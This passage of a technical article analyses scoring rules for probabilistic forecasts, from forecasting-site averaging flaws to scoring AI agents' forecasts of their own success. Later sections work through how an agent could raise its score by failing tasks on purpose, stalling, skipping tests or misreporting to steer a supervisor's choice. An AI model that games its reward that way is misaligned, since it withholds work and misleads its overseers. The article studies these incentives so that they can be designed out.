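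The IARPA tournament used the same kind of daily average. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the flaw to IARPA at the time, but that other participants voted against correcting it. The company's in-house platform for its best forecasters uses a proper scoring rule. Sempere and Lawsen suspect that the flaw also contributed to the tournament's well-known finding that pushing a crowd's average forecast towards 0 or 1 improves its score. If an event has a 60 percent chance of happening halfway through a question and no chance afterwards, reporting 75 percent instead of 60 during the first half lowers the expected loss from 0.168 to 0.150. They guess that the overall effect on the finding was small.

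The public site appears to have kept the rule. According to GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in August 2023, the site computes a Brier score for each day a user had an active forecast and averages these scores. Questions about whether something will happen "before" or "by" a date generally close as soon as it happens, so how long they stay open depends on the outcome.

For its leaderboards, the site subtracts the crowd's median daily score from the user's average and multiplies the difference by the share of "possible days" on which the user had a forecast. Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't help, because a single user barely affects it. The multiplication would help if "possible days" ran until the scheduled closing date. The FAQ doesn't define the term, but Sempere and Lawsen say the count ends when the question resolves, which leaves the flaw in place.

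### Counting zero after an early ending

Metaculus, another forecasting site, instead averages a user's score over the whole period from the opening date to the scheduled closing date, according to its *Scores FAQ*. If a question resolves early, the remaining days count as zero. One of the FAQ's examples is a question about whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve "Yes" at any time but "No" only in 2030. Without the zeros, a user could gain an advantage by reporting nearly 100 percent at first and lowering the forecast later.

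The zeros work because they fix the weights in advance. On a question scheduled for 30 days, each day's forecast has a weight of 1/30, however soon the question resolves, so W1 equals W0 and p* equals q. In the earlier example with runs of 10 and 30 steps, scoring every run over 30 steps gives an expected loss of 0.083 for the honest 0.5 and 0.104 for 0.75, so honesty is best again. Sempere and Lawsen recommend the same change for Good Judgment Open. In their proof, each day is a separate question with its own proper score and a preset weight.

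(The two sources use the word "truncation" in opposite ways. Metaculus calls its remedy "score truncation", while Sempere and Lawsen call the flawed rule "truncating the participation rate".)

Any fixed number could serve as the filler and preserve the incentive to be honest, since no report could change it. On a Brier loss, zero is a perfect score, so with a filler of zero, an agent that can choose when to stop might gain by stopping early. On Metaculus' Baseline score, a forecast of 50 percent earns zero.

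Users find the zeros for the days after a question resolves confusing. Someone who earns 80 points a day on a year-long question that resolves after 30 days averages 6.6. Everyone else on that question has the same number of zeros, so they don't change the ranking among people who forecast from the start, but they make the question count for less in a user's total.

### Forecasters who prefer early rewards

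Fixed weights don't fully solve the problem if forecasters care about when they receive their score. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, a highly ranked forecaster comments on a question about antitrust lawsuits against technology companies. He writes that a "Yes" would soon earn him many points, whereas a "No" would come years later, when he probably wouldn't care.

Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, analyse this incentive. Alice leads Bob 1–0 in a best-of-three series, and a forecaster receives her reward as soon as somebody wins. If each match is a coin toss, Alice has a 75 percent chance of winning the series, including a 50 percent chance of winning it in the next match. Bob can only win in the last match. Now suppose the forecaster values a reward after the next match 20 percent more than the same reward one match later. She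 then gives extra weight to an outcome in which Alice wins, and her best report is

(0.75 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.77

This is p* again, but the outcome-dependent weights come from the forecaster's preferences instead of the evaluator's formula. The bias would be downwards if the question asked about Bob. If an event could either happen early or become impossible early, the direction of the bias would depend on which was more likely and when. Hoga and Lehmann prove a similar result for forecasts of when an event will happen, where impatient forecasters shift their whole distribution towards earlier dates.

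They also report strong evidence of this behaviour in Metaculus tournament data and conclude that existing forecasts probably overstate the chance of early events. Since Metaculus already fixes its weights, the site's zeros evidently don't remove the incentive. Paying everyone on the scheduled closing date would remove it, but forecasters would have to be willing to wait.

For an agent whose developer computes all scores after every run has finished, there's no delay to discount, and only the evaluator's weights matter.

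### Trajectory scores normalised by length

The same issue affects the Trajectory Proper Score as Raghu and colleagues apply it. They recalculate the weights for each run so that the weights sum to 1 over its length T. Under their default schedule, which favours early reports, the first report has a weight of 2/(T + 1), which is 0.182 in a 10-step run and 0.065 in a 30-step run.

Raghu and colleagues don't work out how this affects a forecaster's incentives, but p* follows directly. If successes again take 10 steps and failures take 30, the best first report is 0.182 / (0.182 + 0.065) = 0.74. The next table applies the formula to later steps and to the other schedules. As before, the forecaster learns nothing before step 10, so the honest report is 0.5 throughout.

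| Schedule, normalised by each run's length | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 9 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Linear, early steps heavier | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Exponential, early steps heavier | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear, late steps heavier | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Under the default schedule, the best report drops from 0.74 to 0.29 although the forecaster has learned nothing. This happens because step 10 has the least weight in a short run, where it comes last, but much more weight in a long run, where it comes early. The exponential schedule almost avoids this problem because its first weight is about a half and each later weight is half the previous one, whatever the run's length. Its disadvantage is that late reports hardly count.

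Raghu and colleagues remark that their theorem assumes a fixed length, and that weights built for each length should be read as applying the theorem separately within each length. But in this example all the 10-step runs succeed and all the 30-step runs fail. The probability of success within one length is therefore 1 or 0, and a forecaster at step 1 doesn't know how long the run will be. The theorem doesn't imply that she should report 0.5, and with these weights she should report a different number.

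The Metaculus remedy is easy to apply here. If no run can exceed 30 steps, the evaluator can compute the weights once for a 30-step run, use them for every run, and count nothing after a run ends. A 10-step run then has a total weight of 0.33 under the uniform schedule and 0.55 under the default one. The evaluator can't make short and long runs count equally without losing the remedy's benefit, unless run length is unrelated to the outcome.

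### Starting late and leaving a forecast standing

A forecaster can also affect her weights by choosing when to start. Suppose she expects a daily Brier loss of 0.25 in the first half of a 100-day question and 0.09 in the second. If her average covers only the days on which she had a forecast, waiting until day 51 lowers her expected average loss from 0.17 to 0.09. She can do this without misreporting any probability, but she then provides no forecasts in the first half, when they would have been most useful.

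Schuler, Murmann and colleagues point out in *Individual foresight* (2025) that most research on the IARPA tournament used such an average. A few studies instead filled in the missing days with the group's average forecast, but that can still reward waiting. If the group's forecast has a loss of 0.20 in the first half of the example, waiting gives her an average of 0.145, which is better than 0.17.

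Metaculus gives a user a score of zero for each day before their first forecast. In one of its examples, a user starts on the second day of a five-day question that resolves "Yes". She forecasts 40 percent, then 70 percent for two days, then 80 percent. Her daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, an average of 27. She has no reason to delay under the Baseline score, since a forecast of 50 percent also scores zero and her honest probability has an expected score at least as high. Under the site's Peer score, which compares users, an average performance scores zero, so a user who expects to do worse than the others may prefer to wait.

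For agents, the evaluator can require a report at every step and replace any missing report with a default chosen beforehand, such as the usual success rate. Skipping a report then earns the same score as reporting the default, so it can't beat an honest report in expectation.

Schuler and colleagues propose giving later errors more weight because forecasting usually gets easier as information arrives, which makes late errors less excusable. Raghu and colleagues' default does the opposite. Schuler and colleagues compared several rules on 498 tournament questions and 9,694 forecasters, and they recommend linearly increasing weights, partly because these gave the "superforecasters" better scores than the other rules did. That is weak support, since the organisers had picked those people for their low Brier scores in the same tournament.

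Both sites also carry a forecast forward until the user changes it. This makes no difference to someone who updates every day, but it matters for someone who forecasts once and never returns. Suppose again that successes take 10 days and failures 30. Under the Metaculus rule, her only forecast will count for 10 of the 30 days if the event happens and for all 30 if it doesn't. Even if she believes 0.5, her best single report is

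(0.5 × 10) / (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30) = 0.25

This is a compromise between 0.5, which is right for the first ten days, and 0, which is right for the rest. Under the Good Judgment Open average, her one forecast makes up the whole average either way, so she should report 0.5. The fixed weights therefore encourage honest forecasts only from people who keep their forecasts up to date. The owner of a Metaculus forecast that has stood for months may have lowered it in advance.

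Metaculus used to add another distortion of this kind. In 2016 it began rewarding users for being right for as long as possible, and its *New scoring system* acknowledged that last-minute forecasts would then have very little effect. The site later gave a 50 percent bonus for a user's final forecast, but only on questions that did not resolve early. For a user who left a forecast standing, the bonus would have given extra weight mainly to outcomes where the event had not happened, which would have been a reason to report a lower probability. Metaculus has since dropped the bonus, saying its drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

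Good Judgment Open doesn't let users withdraw a forecast, because they might do so once they saw that it would score badly. Evaluators of agents face the same temptation if they can discard reports after seeing how a run went.

A simpler option is to score only the forecast in effect at a time set in advance, which Metaculus calls a "spot" score. The forecast's weight then doesn't depend on how long the question stays open or how many times the forecaster updates. But, as with scoring only the last report, the evaluator learns nothing about the forecasts at other times.

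### Runs without an observed outcome

Statisticians call a run censored when a step limit ends it before its outcome is known. Leaving censored runs out can bias the scores. Suppose half of all runs succeed at step 10, the other half fail at step 30, and the limit is 20 steps. Every failure is then left out, so a forecaster who always reports 1 gets a perfect score, while one who honestly reports 0.5 looks too cautious.

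Raghu and colleagues show how to keep these runs without knowing their outcomes. Let Z be the step at which the run stopped and q_Z the true probability, given the history up to that point, that it would have succeeded if it had continued. The evaluator scores each report against both possible outcomes and weights them by this probability:

q_Z S(F_t, 1) + (1 − q_Z) S(F_t, 0)

If a run stops at step 30 with q_Z = 0.2, the forecaster's report of 0.6 at step 5 has a Brier loss of 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.32. Runs that finish are scored against their actual outcomes.

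The correction gives honest forecasters the best expected score because replacing an unknown outcome with its probability, q_Z, leaves the expected score unchanged. From any step t, some continuations finish and reveal Y, while others stop with some value of q_Z, and the average of these outcomes and probabilities is q_t. The guarantee covers only the reports that the forecaster made, not those she would have made after the stop.

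Raghu and colleagues assume that, for a given task, the time at which the evaluator would stop the run is independent of when its outcome would have become clear. They also assume that the stop gives no further information about the outcome to someone who already knows the run's history. A fixed step limit satisfies both assumptions. A supervisor who stops runs that look hopeless violates the first assumption, and also violates the second if she knows something that isn't in the history.

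However, their proof for the corrected score uses only the second assumption, so the correction should still work if the supervisor bases her decision on the same history the forecaster has seen, as long as the evaluator can estimate q_Z.

### Estimating the missing probability

The obvious way to estimate q_Z is to restart the run from where it stopped several times and count how often it succeeds. Raghu and colleagues use repeated continuations to check their formula. A single continuation is enough to keep the score proper, because the estimate only has to be right on average, given the history at each earlier step. One continuation yields a 1 with probability q_Z and a 0 otherwise, so it averages q_Z. More continuations make the score less noisy. If restarting is possible, the evaluator can often raise the limit for the censored runs and score the results.

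A statistical model can supply the estimate when restarting is impossible, but its errors change the forecaster's incentives. If 40 percent of runs are censored from a given point and the model overestimates their chance of success by 0.1 on average, the report with the best expected score is too high by 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Raghu and colleagues show that, for the Brier loss and other bounded scores, the error in the measured advantage of honest reporting is at most proportional to this bias, while the log score has no such limit.

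The forecaster's own last report is a poor substitute for q_Z because she would be scored against her own forecast. If she reported 1 throughout a censored run, the formula would treat success as certain and give her a Brier loss of zero.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients leave a study early. One method they use is inverse probability of censoring weighting, which Raghu and colleagues suggest for stops that depend on how the run is going. If a finished run had a 25 percent chance of being observed to the end, the evaluator counts it four times so that it also represents similar runs that were stopped. This doesn't work for a hard step limit. A run that needs 40 steps has no chance of finishing under a 30-step limit, so no finished run can represent it.

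### Counting unfinished runs as failures

Estimating q_Z takes extra work, so Raghu and colleagues also offer a shortcut that sets it to zero and scores every censored run as a failure. They are explicit that this changes what an honest forecaster should report. The best report is no longer the probability of eventual success but the probability that the run finishes within the limit and succeeds:

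m_t = P(the run finishes and Y = 1 | H_t)

Suppose a run has a 60 percent chance of eventual success, but a third of the successes would need more steps than the limit allows. If runs cut off at the limit are scored as failures, a report of 0.4 minimises the expected Brier loss, and reporting 0.6 adds 0.04 to it. The best report equals the chance of eventual success only if none of the runs cut off would have succeeded.

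Raghu and colleagues applied the shortcut to WebShop, the simulated online shop. They started with 500 runs by Gemma 4 31B, but 192 broke off because the agent produced malformed output that the software could not read. They excluded these runs because such errors are probably more common when a run is going badly, which would violate their assumptions. Of the other 308 runs, 163 finished and 145 reached the step limit.

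The runs that reached the limit lasted 30.0 steps, while those that finished averaged 9.9. But the model's stated confidence differed by only 0.007 between the two groups, so it barely reflected how likely a run was to reach the limit.

On the 163 finished runs, the corrected confidence had an average log score of −0.816. Adding the 145 censored runs as failures raised the average to −0.657. The increase of 0.159 nats is clearly not noise (95 percent confidence interval 0.133 to 0.188), but it occurred because low forecasts score well on runs counted as failures. Forecasting did not improve, since the forecasts for the finished runs are the same in both averages.

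A forecaster needs little skill to get this increase, as a rough reconstruction shows. The two averages imply that the censored runs scored −0.478 on average, which is the score for a constant report of 0.38 when the run counts as a failure. If the reports on finished runs were also about 0.38, roughly 69 percent of those runs must have succeeded to produce the score of −0.816. A forecaster who reported 0.38 at every step of every run would then show the same increase from −0.816 to −0.657 without distinguishing any run from any other.

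On these figures, 0.38 was much too low for the finished runs. Reporting 0.5 every time would have scored −0.693 on them, better than the model's −0.816. The 0.38 is close to the 37 percent success rate obtained by counting all the censored runs as failures, which suggests that the statistical correction had been fitted with those labels.

The size of the increase after the exact correction depends on how many censored runs would have succeeded with more time. In the same reconstruction, the overall score would be about −0.70 if 20 percent of them would have succeeded and about −0.77 if half would have. The increase would disappear at 69 percent. Nobody continued the runs, so the true percentage is unknown.

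Counting censored runs as failures can also lower a score sharply. Raghu and colleagues tested five confidence signals, and only the one based on the probabilities of the model's generated tokens averaged above 0.5. Its log score fell by 2.07 nats with this change, while the scores of the other four rose. Whether the score rises or falls therefore depends largely on whether the forecasts were high or low.

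Whether to exclude the 192 broken runs depends on whether the forecast is meant to describe the whole system or only the model's choices when the software can read them. If a shopping agent's malformed output ends its run, the customer doesn't get the product, and the run has arguably failed. A forecaster at the first step can't know whether the output will break later, so her probability of success should allow for that chance. An evaluator who drops these runs will make her look too pessimistic.

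### Success within the limit

A cleaner solution is to ask for the probability that the agent will succeed within 30 steps. Every run then has a known outcome, because a run that reaches the limit without success counts as a failure. Scoring requires no estimates of missing outcomes or assumptions about censoring. The arithmetic is the same as in the shortcut, but the forecaster now knows which event she is forecasting. Combined with weights computed for 30 steps, this method handles both unequal run lengths and unknown outcomes.

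A step limit changes the event being forecast to success within that limit. As the limit approaches, the forecast should fall for an agent that is making steady but slow progress, even if the agent would probably succeed with more time. This forecast is useful to someone who can't extend the budget. Someone deciding whether to allow another 20 steps needs the probability of success with those extra steps, because a low forecast for 30 steps doesn't show whether the task is hopeless or nearly done. Forecasts made under different limits also aren't comparable, just as the chance of rain by noon isn't comparable with the chance of rain by midnight.

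An evaluator who needs both can ask for several probabilities at once, such as success within 10, 20 and 30 steps. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for something to happen, a forecaster gives a whole curve G(s), the probability that the event happens by time s. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) study how to score such curves when observation stops at a fixed time τ. One of their applications is a flood forecast for the next 168 hours, where the timing of any later flood doesn't matter.

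One suitable score adds up the Brier losses for every time up to the limit:

∫ from 0 to τ of (G(s) − 1{event has happened by s})² ds

At each time s before τ, the evaluator knows whether the event has happened, so a run that reaches the limit can still be scored. The score is proper for the part of the curve up to τ and ignores the rest. Its weights are fixed because the integral always runs to τ, even if the event happens early. In that case, the evaluator continues to score the curve the forecaster gave at the start.

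Unlike a sequence of revised forecasts, the curve can't fall as s increases, but a forecaster can issue a new curve at every step. Each curve would show how an agent's chance of success depends on its remaining budget, which a supervisor needs to know when deciding whether to extend the limit.

Taggart and colleagues prove that when observation stops at τ, quantiles such as the median time still have suitable scores, but the average time does not. Two agents might behave identically for the first 30 steps, after which one needs 10 more and the other needs 1,000. A record that stops at step 30 can't show which forecaster estimated the average better.

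## Forecasters whose own actions affect the outcome

An agent's chance of success depends on more than its step limit. Raghu and colleagues define q_t for a fixed agent in a fixed setting, including the randomness of its tasks and tools. Suppose an engineer saves a half-finished repair, restarts the agent from that point ten times and sees it succeed six times. A stronger agent given the same files and history might succeed nine times. Both 0.6 and 0.9 are good estimates of q_t for their respective agents, because q_t depends on the agent as well as the repair job.

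A new model version, a different prompt or an extra tool can therefore change q_t while the task stays the same. A forecaster who learned from last month's agent may be badly wrong about this month's. The proof that honest reporting is best still holds, because it only requires that the forecaster's reports don't change the run.

In practice, a forecaster's reports often affect the outcome. A supervisor may step in when she sees a low reported probability. An agent may also react to its own report, as in the system by Zhang and colleagues, where the agent reconsiders an action whenever its confidence falls below a threshold.

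### When a low report brings help

Suppose an agent would succeed half the time on its own, and a person rescues the run whenever the agent reports a probability of success below 0.8. Any report below 0.8 then makes success certain, and any other report leaves the probability at 0.5, so no report can be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a similar example about Covid-19, in which a forecast of many infections leads to social distancing, which keeps infections low.

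The agent can still choose the report with the best score. Reporting 0.5 gives a Brier loss of 0.25, because the run then succeeds. Reporting 0.8 gives an expected loss of 0.34, while reporting 0.79 gives 0.044. An agent trained on this loss would learn to report a number just below the threshold, which is neither its chance of succeeding alone nor its chance of succeeding with help.

The influence of a report is usually more gradual. Write f(p) for the probability of success after the agent reports p. A report is honest if f(p) = p, which Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a fixed point. At least one exists if f has no jumps. The expected Brier loss is

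f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))²

In the ordinary case the forecaster can't change the first term. Here she can reduce it by making the outcome more predictable, even if her report becomes slightly wrong. Setting the slope of this expression to zero shows that a best report between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½)

where f′(p) is the change in the probability of success per unit change in the report. The best report is therefore honest only if it is 0.5 or if small changes to it have no influence.

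Suppose a person checks on the agent more often when its report p is low, so that the true probability is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.4p. The honest report is 0.643, but the best-scoring report is 0.611, which makes the true probability 0.656. Reporting slightly too low improves the agent's score because the extra help moves the true probability further from 0.5, but the gain is only 0.002.

The distortion can be much larger when a higher forecast makes the event more likely. If a confident forecast brings a project more support, the true probability after a report of p might be f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The honest report is then 0.6, with an expected loss of 0.24. Reporting 1 raises the true probability to 0.8 and lowers the expected loss to 0.20, the lowest possible.

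Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has this problem for some kinds of influence, and that if the influence is smooth and drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the best report between 0 and 1 is almost never honest. In their simulations with two outcomes and the Brier loss, the largest error was half the slope of f for slopes up to 0.5. They simulated only cases where a higher report makes the outcome more likely, but the formula above gives the same limit for reports that trigger help gradually.

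For two outcomes, they also construct scoring rules that keep the error as small as the evaluator likes, if she knows a limit on the slope. These rules are impractical because the penalty for a small error grows exponentially with the probability. With a slope of at most 0.4 and a permitted error of 0.01, the rule would have to penalize an error near a probability of 2/3 roughly 800 times as heavily as the same error near 1/2. For three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper scores can reward manipulation and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids it in his model.

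Another approach is to improve the report while holding the outcome's probability fixed, then observe the new probability and repeat. With f(p) = 0.9 − 0.4p, a forecaster who starts at 0.5 and keeps replacing her report with the success rate it produced would report 0.7, 0.62 and 0.652, and eventually settle at the honest report of 0.643. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods of this kind lead to honest reports under suitable conditions. This approach fails in the sharp-threshold example, where the reports would alternate between 0.5 and 1 forever.

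### Forecasts for each possible decision

The supervisor can avoid this circularity by asking for two probabilities, one for success if nobody steps in and one for success if somebody does. In the threshold example, the correct answers are 0.5 and 1, whatever she decides. This works if the reports affect the outcome only through her decision. If a low report also makes the agent more careful, the correct answers again depend on what is reported.

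Correct answers now exist, but scoring them is difficult because the supervisor sees only the result of the action she chooses. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), who found this problem. In a version with agents, a run has a 0.5 chance of success if it continues and a 0.25 chance if it restarts, and the supervisor picks whichever option the forecaster rates higher. If the forecaster reports honestly, the supervisor continues the run, and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for continuing and 0.25 for restarting, the supervisor restarts the run, and the expected loss is 0.19. The false 0.2 is never scored, because nobody finds out what would have happened if the run had continued, but it halves the supervisor's chance of success.

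Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores can't solve this problem for every way forecasts might influence decisions. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that honesty about every option is strictly best for the forecaster only if the supervisor has some chance of choosing each option.

The supervisor could, for example, choose the better-looking option 90 percent of the time and the other one 10 percent of the time, and divide each score by the probability of the choice she made. The score for the rarely chosen option is then multiplied by ten whenever that option is chosen, so on average both forecasts count equally. The forecaster can no longer gain by steering the decision, and reporting the false 0.2 adds 0.09 to her expected loss. However, the supervisor now sometimes chooses the worse option, which lowers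 her chance of success from 0.5 to 0.475.

Randomising is a bad idea when the wrong choice might delete a customer's data. If the software can copy the run, the supervisor can try both options and score both forecasts. If it can't, she can give the forecaster a stake in the result. Boeken and colleagues analyse a reward that adds a small proper score to the supervisor's own payoff. A forecaster who receives 1 for a success, plus 0.2 times (1 − Brier loss), expects 0.65 from the honest reports above and 0.41 from the false ones. The added score must be small enough not to outweigh the difference between the options, which here is 0.25. The reward makes the forecaster honest about the option the supervisor chooses, but not necessarily about the others.

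### Separating ability from self-knowledge

When agents forecast their own success, their scores depend on both their ability and how accurately they estimate it. An agent that always fails and always reports a 0% chance of success has a perfect Brier loss. The next table compares this agent with four others that each report one probability before every task. The reference is the loss an agent would get by always forecasting its own success rate.

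| Agent | Success rate | Brier loss | Reference loss | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails, reports 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 0.9 chance on every task, reports 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0 |
| 0.5 chance on every task, reports 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.9 chance on half the tasks and 0.1 on the rest, reports each correctly | 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 chance on every task, reports 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.110 | 0.048 | −1.32 |

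The last agent overstates its chance of success sixfold, but because it fails so predictably, its loss is less than half that of the agent that honestly reports 0.5.

Comparing each agent with its own reference corrects for this. The skill in the last column is 1 minus the ratio of the Brier loss to the reference loss, so it is positive only if the agent beats the constant forecast. Raghu and colleagues include such a base-rate reference in their experiments. Gemma's uncorrected Brier loss was twice as high on HotpotQA as on StrategyQA, but the difference was much smaller relative to the constant forecast. Gemma's loss was 47 percent higher than the constant forecast's on HotpotQA and 34 percent higher on StrategyQA.

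Like AUROC, skill can be high just because an agent can tell the easy tasks in a mixture from the hard ones. An agent could create such a mixture by failing some tasks on purpose. Suppose it has a 0.9 chance of success on every task and reports 0.9, which gives it a skill of 0. If it deliberately fails half the tasks and reports 0 on those, its success rate drops to 0.45 and its skill rises to 0.82.

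The obvious safeguard is to publish the success rate next to the score. Readers can then see that the agent with a perfect Brier loss never succeeds, and that the agent with a skill of 0.82 solves half as many tasks as it could. The two measures will sometimes rank agents differently, but users who need completed work may reasonably prefer a different agent than users who need reliable warnings.

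If the engineer can restart runs, she can measure the error in a report directly. She continues the run n times from the point of the report F and finds that a share s of the continuations succeed. The squared difference (F − s)² overstates the error on average, because s varies by chance. An unbiased estimate of (F − q_t)² is

(F − s)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

Boeken and colleagues prove this for repeated outcomes that follow the same forecast, which continuations from a saved state provide. If the agent reported 0.6 and 3 of 10 continuations succeed, the estimate is 0.09 − 0.023 = 0.067. Individual estimates can be negative, so the engineer has to average over many reports. The agent and its surroundings must also stay the same in every continuation. If a supervisor would have reacted to the report, the continuations have to include her reaction.

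This method removes the q(1 − q) part of the loss, which depends on ability and luck. In the table, the first four agents would have an error of zero and the last one an error of 0.0625. The method needs much more computing than a base-rate reference, since 10 continuations from each of 200 reports means 2,000 partial runs. It also gives full marks to the agent that always fails, because that agent's reports are correct. Predicting constant failure is easy, so the success rate is still needed.

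If several forecasters predict the same recorded runs, none of them can improve its score by being a worse agent. The comparison shows which forecaster is best at judging the recorded agent's work, which is useful for choosing a monitor, but it doesn't measure how well each forecaster predicts its own performance.

### When failing on purpose pays

Once a developer uses the score as a training reward, an agent's influence over the outcome becomes a practical problem. Suppose an agent receives R for success and loses the Brier loss of each of its T reports. Assume that its chance of success is q throughout the run and that it reports q honestly. Its expected reward is

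Rq − Tq(1 − q)

It can also fail on purpose and report 0 every time, for a reward of exactly 0. That is better if Rq is less than Tq(1 − q), which means

q < 1 − R/T

With R = 1 and T = 10, an agent gains by failing on purpose whenever q is below 0.9. An agent that would succeed 80 percent of the time expects 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8 from an honest attempt, so it does better by giving up.

The agent doesn't need to plan any of this. With the same R and T, an agent's expected reward falls from −1.4 to −2.0 when its success rate improves from 20 to 40 percent. The reward keeps falling until q reaches 0.45, and it becomes positive only once q passes 0.9. Training that starts with a weak agent could therefore push it towards failure, because each small improvement makes its results less predictable.

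A constant q is the worst case for a given starting chance. If the agent learns during the run whether it will succeed, its later reports move closer to 0 or 1 and their expected losses shrink. It might then try to succeed at first and give up only if success begins to look doubtful.

The problem disappears if the weights on the reports sum to 1. With R = 1, the expected reward is then

q − q(1 − q) = q²

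which is never below zero and always rises with q. The same holds in the middle of a run, because the remaining reports have a total weight of less than 1. In general, R has to be at least as large as the total weight of the reports. Chen and colleagues mention related work by Shi and others (2009) on experts who can act on the outcome they forecast, which designs "principal-aligned" rules so that only helpful actions pay. A reward of q² has that property.

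Under the log score, normalising the weights doesn't remove the incentive to fail on purpose. With R = 1 and weights that sum to 1, a forecaster still does better by failing on purpose and reporting 0 whenever q is below about 0.65. Raising R to 5 lowers this threshold to about 0.02, but no value of R eliminates it, because the expected loss from an honest report shrinks more slowly than q as q approaches zero. This is a good reason to prefer a bounded score such as the Brier loss when the forecaster can affect its own success.

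### Stopping early and stalling

The agent can also affect the number of reports. If each report adds a loss, the agent can reduce its total loss by finishing sooner. Suppose it can submit its work now with a 0.6 chance of success, or test it for five more steps and raise the chance to 0.8. It reports once if it submits now and six times if it tests. With R = 1 and unweighted Brier losses, submitting now has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 and testing has an expected value of 0.8 − 6 × 0.16 = −0.16, so the agent skips the tests.

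If a developer tries to fix this by rewarding each report with 1 minus its Brier loss, the agent benefits from stalling. The best report at each step is the same as before, but each extra step now adds at least 0.75 to the expected reward if the agent reports honestly. Doing nothing for five steps and then submitting the same work raises the agent's expected reward from 1.36 to 5.16.

| Reward | Submit now | Test for five steps | Idle for five steps |
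|---|---|---|---|
| Success minus each Brier loss | 0.36 | −0.16 | −0.84 |
| Success plus (1 − Brier loss) for each report | 1.36 | 5.84 | 5.16 |
| Success minus each Brier loss divided by 30 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

The last row uses weights fixed in advance for a limit of 30 steps, with no loss after the run ends. The agent now tests its work and has no reason to idle.

The score given to the steps left after a run ends matters more here than on a public forecasting site. Metaculus can use zero because its users rarely control when a question resolves, but an agent often decides when to stop. If the reward is 1 minus the Brier loss, with the same weights of 1/30 and zero for unused steps, the agent still scores higher by idling (0.75) than by submitting now (0.63). To prevent this, the developer would have to give the agent a perfect 1 for every unused step, which has the same effect as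 the last row.

Even then, the agent has a small reason to stop early, since each remaining honest report has an expected loss of up to 0.25 times its weight. With 20 of 30 steps left, stopping can reduce its expected loss by at most 0.17. The developer can make this incentive less important by increasing R. Averaging the losses over each run's own length would also remove the reward for skipping tests in this example, but it would bring back the incentive to misreport that arises when successful and failed runs differ in length.

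Another approach is to train the two behaviours separately, rewarding the agent's actions for success and using the proper score to reward only the words that state its probability. This resembles Oesterheld and colleagues' method of holding the outcome fixed while improving the report. The separation is imperfect because the same model produces both the actions and the reports, and its earlier reports may influence its later actions. Its chance of success also changes as it learns, so a probability that was right earlier in training may later be too low.

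### Training that scores every interim report

Two recent experiments used proper scores to train language models to forecast news events. The models could not affect these events, so the experiments test whether such training improves forecasts, but not whether it teaches agents to fail, stop or stall. The ALFWorld experiment in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* comes closer to testing that, because its agent forecast its own success. Training did not lower the agent's success rate.

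In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored every interim forecast. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight language model, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model forecast each event on several dates, for a total of 3,965 event-date pairs. Each time, it could search and read only articles available by that date before giving a probability for each possible outcome. The reward was the negative Brier score for that date, plus a penalty for badly formatted output. The schedule fixed the dates, so the model could not choose how many forecasts to make.

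A forecasting model's avoidable loss can be split into two parts. The information gap is the loss from not finding evidence that was available. The reporting gap is the loss from not giving the probability that the collected evidence supports. Suppose all the available articles would justify a forecast of 0.9 for half the events and 0.5 for the other half, but the model never finds the article that separates them. The evidence it has justifies 0.7 each time, but the model reports 0.8. On the usual Brier scale, the information gap is 0.2² = 0.04 and the reporting gap is 0.1² = 0.01. Their sum, 0.05, is the model's average excess loss over a forecaster who found everything and reported honestly.

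The reporting gap includes poor reasoning as well as deliberate misreporting. A model that reads the right article but misunderstands it has a reporting gap even if it states what it believes.

Ye and colleagues tested the model on 797 forecasts for 230 later events from Forecast-Dojo, the collection that also supplied the training events, and on 343 questions from the FutureX benchmark. They report Brier losses on a scale from 0 to 2.

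| GLM-4.5-Air | Forecast-Dojo: Brier loss | Accuracy | FutureX: Brier loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 | 51.3% |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 | 53.2% |
| Trained on several dates, with a notebook | 0.630 | 49.3% | 0.545 | 55.2% |
| Trained on several dates, without a notebook | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 | 57.9% |

Training on several dates per event improved early forecasts the most. The several-date version without a notebook had a Brier loss 0.072 lower than the one-date version when more than 14 days remained, but only 0.017 lower in the last three days. Both versions trained on the same events with the same number of updates, but the several-date version trained on almost four times as many different forecasting situations. Some of its advantage may come from this variety, which a developer could also get from more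 events with one date each.

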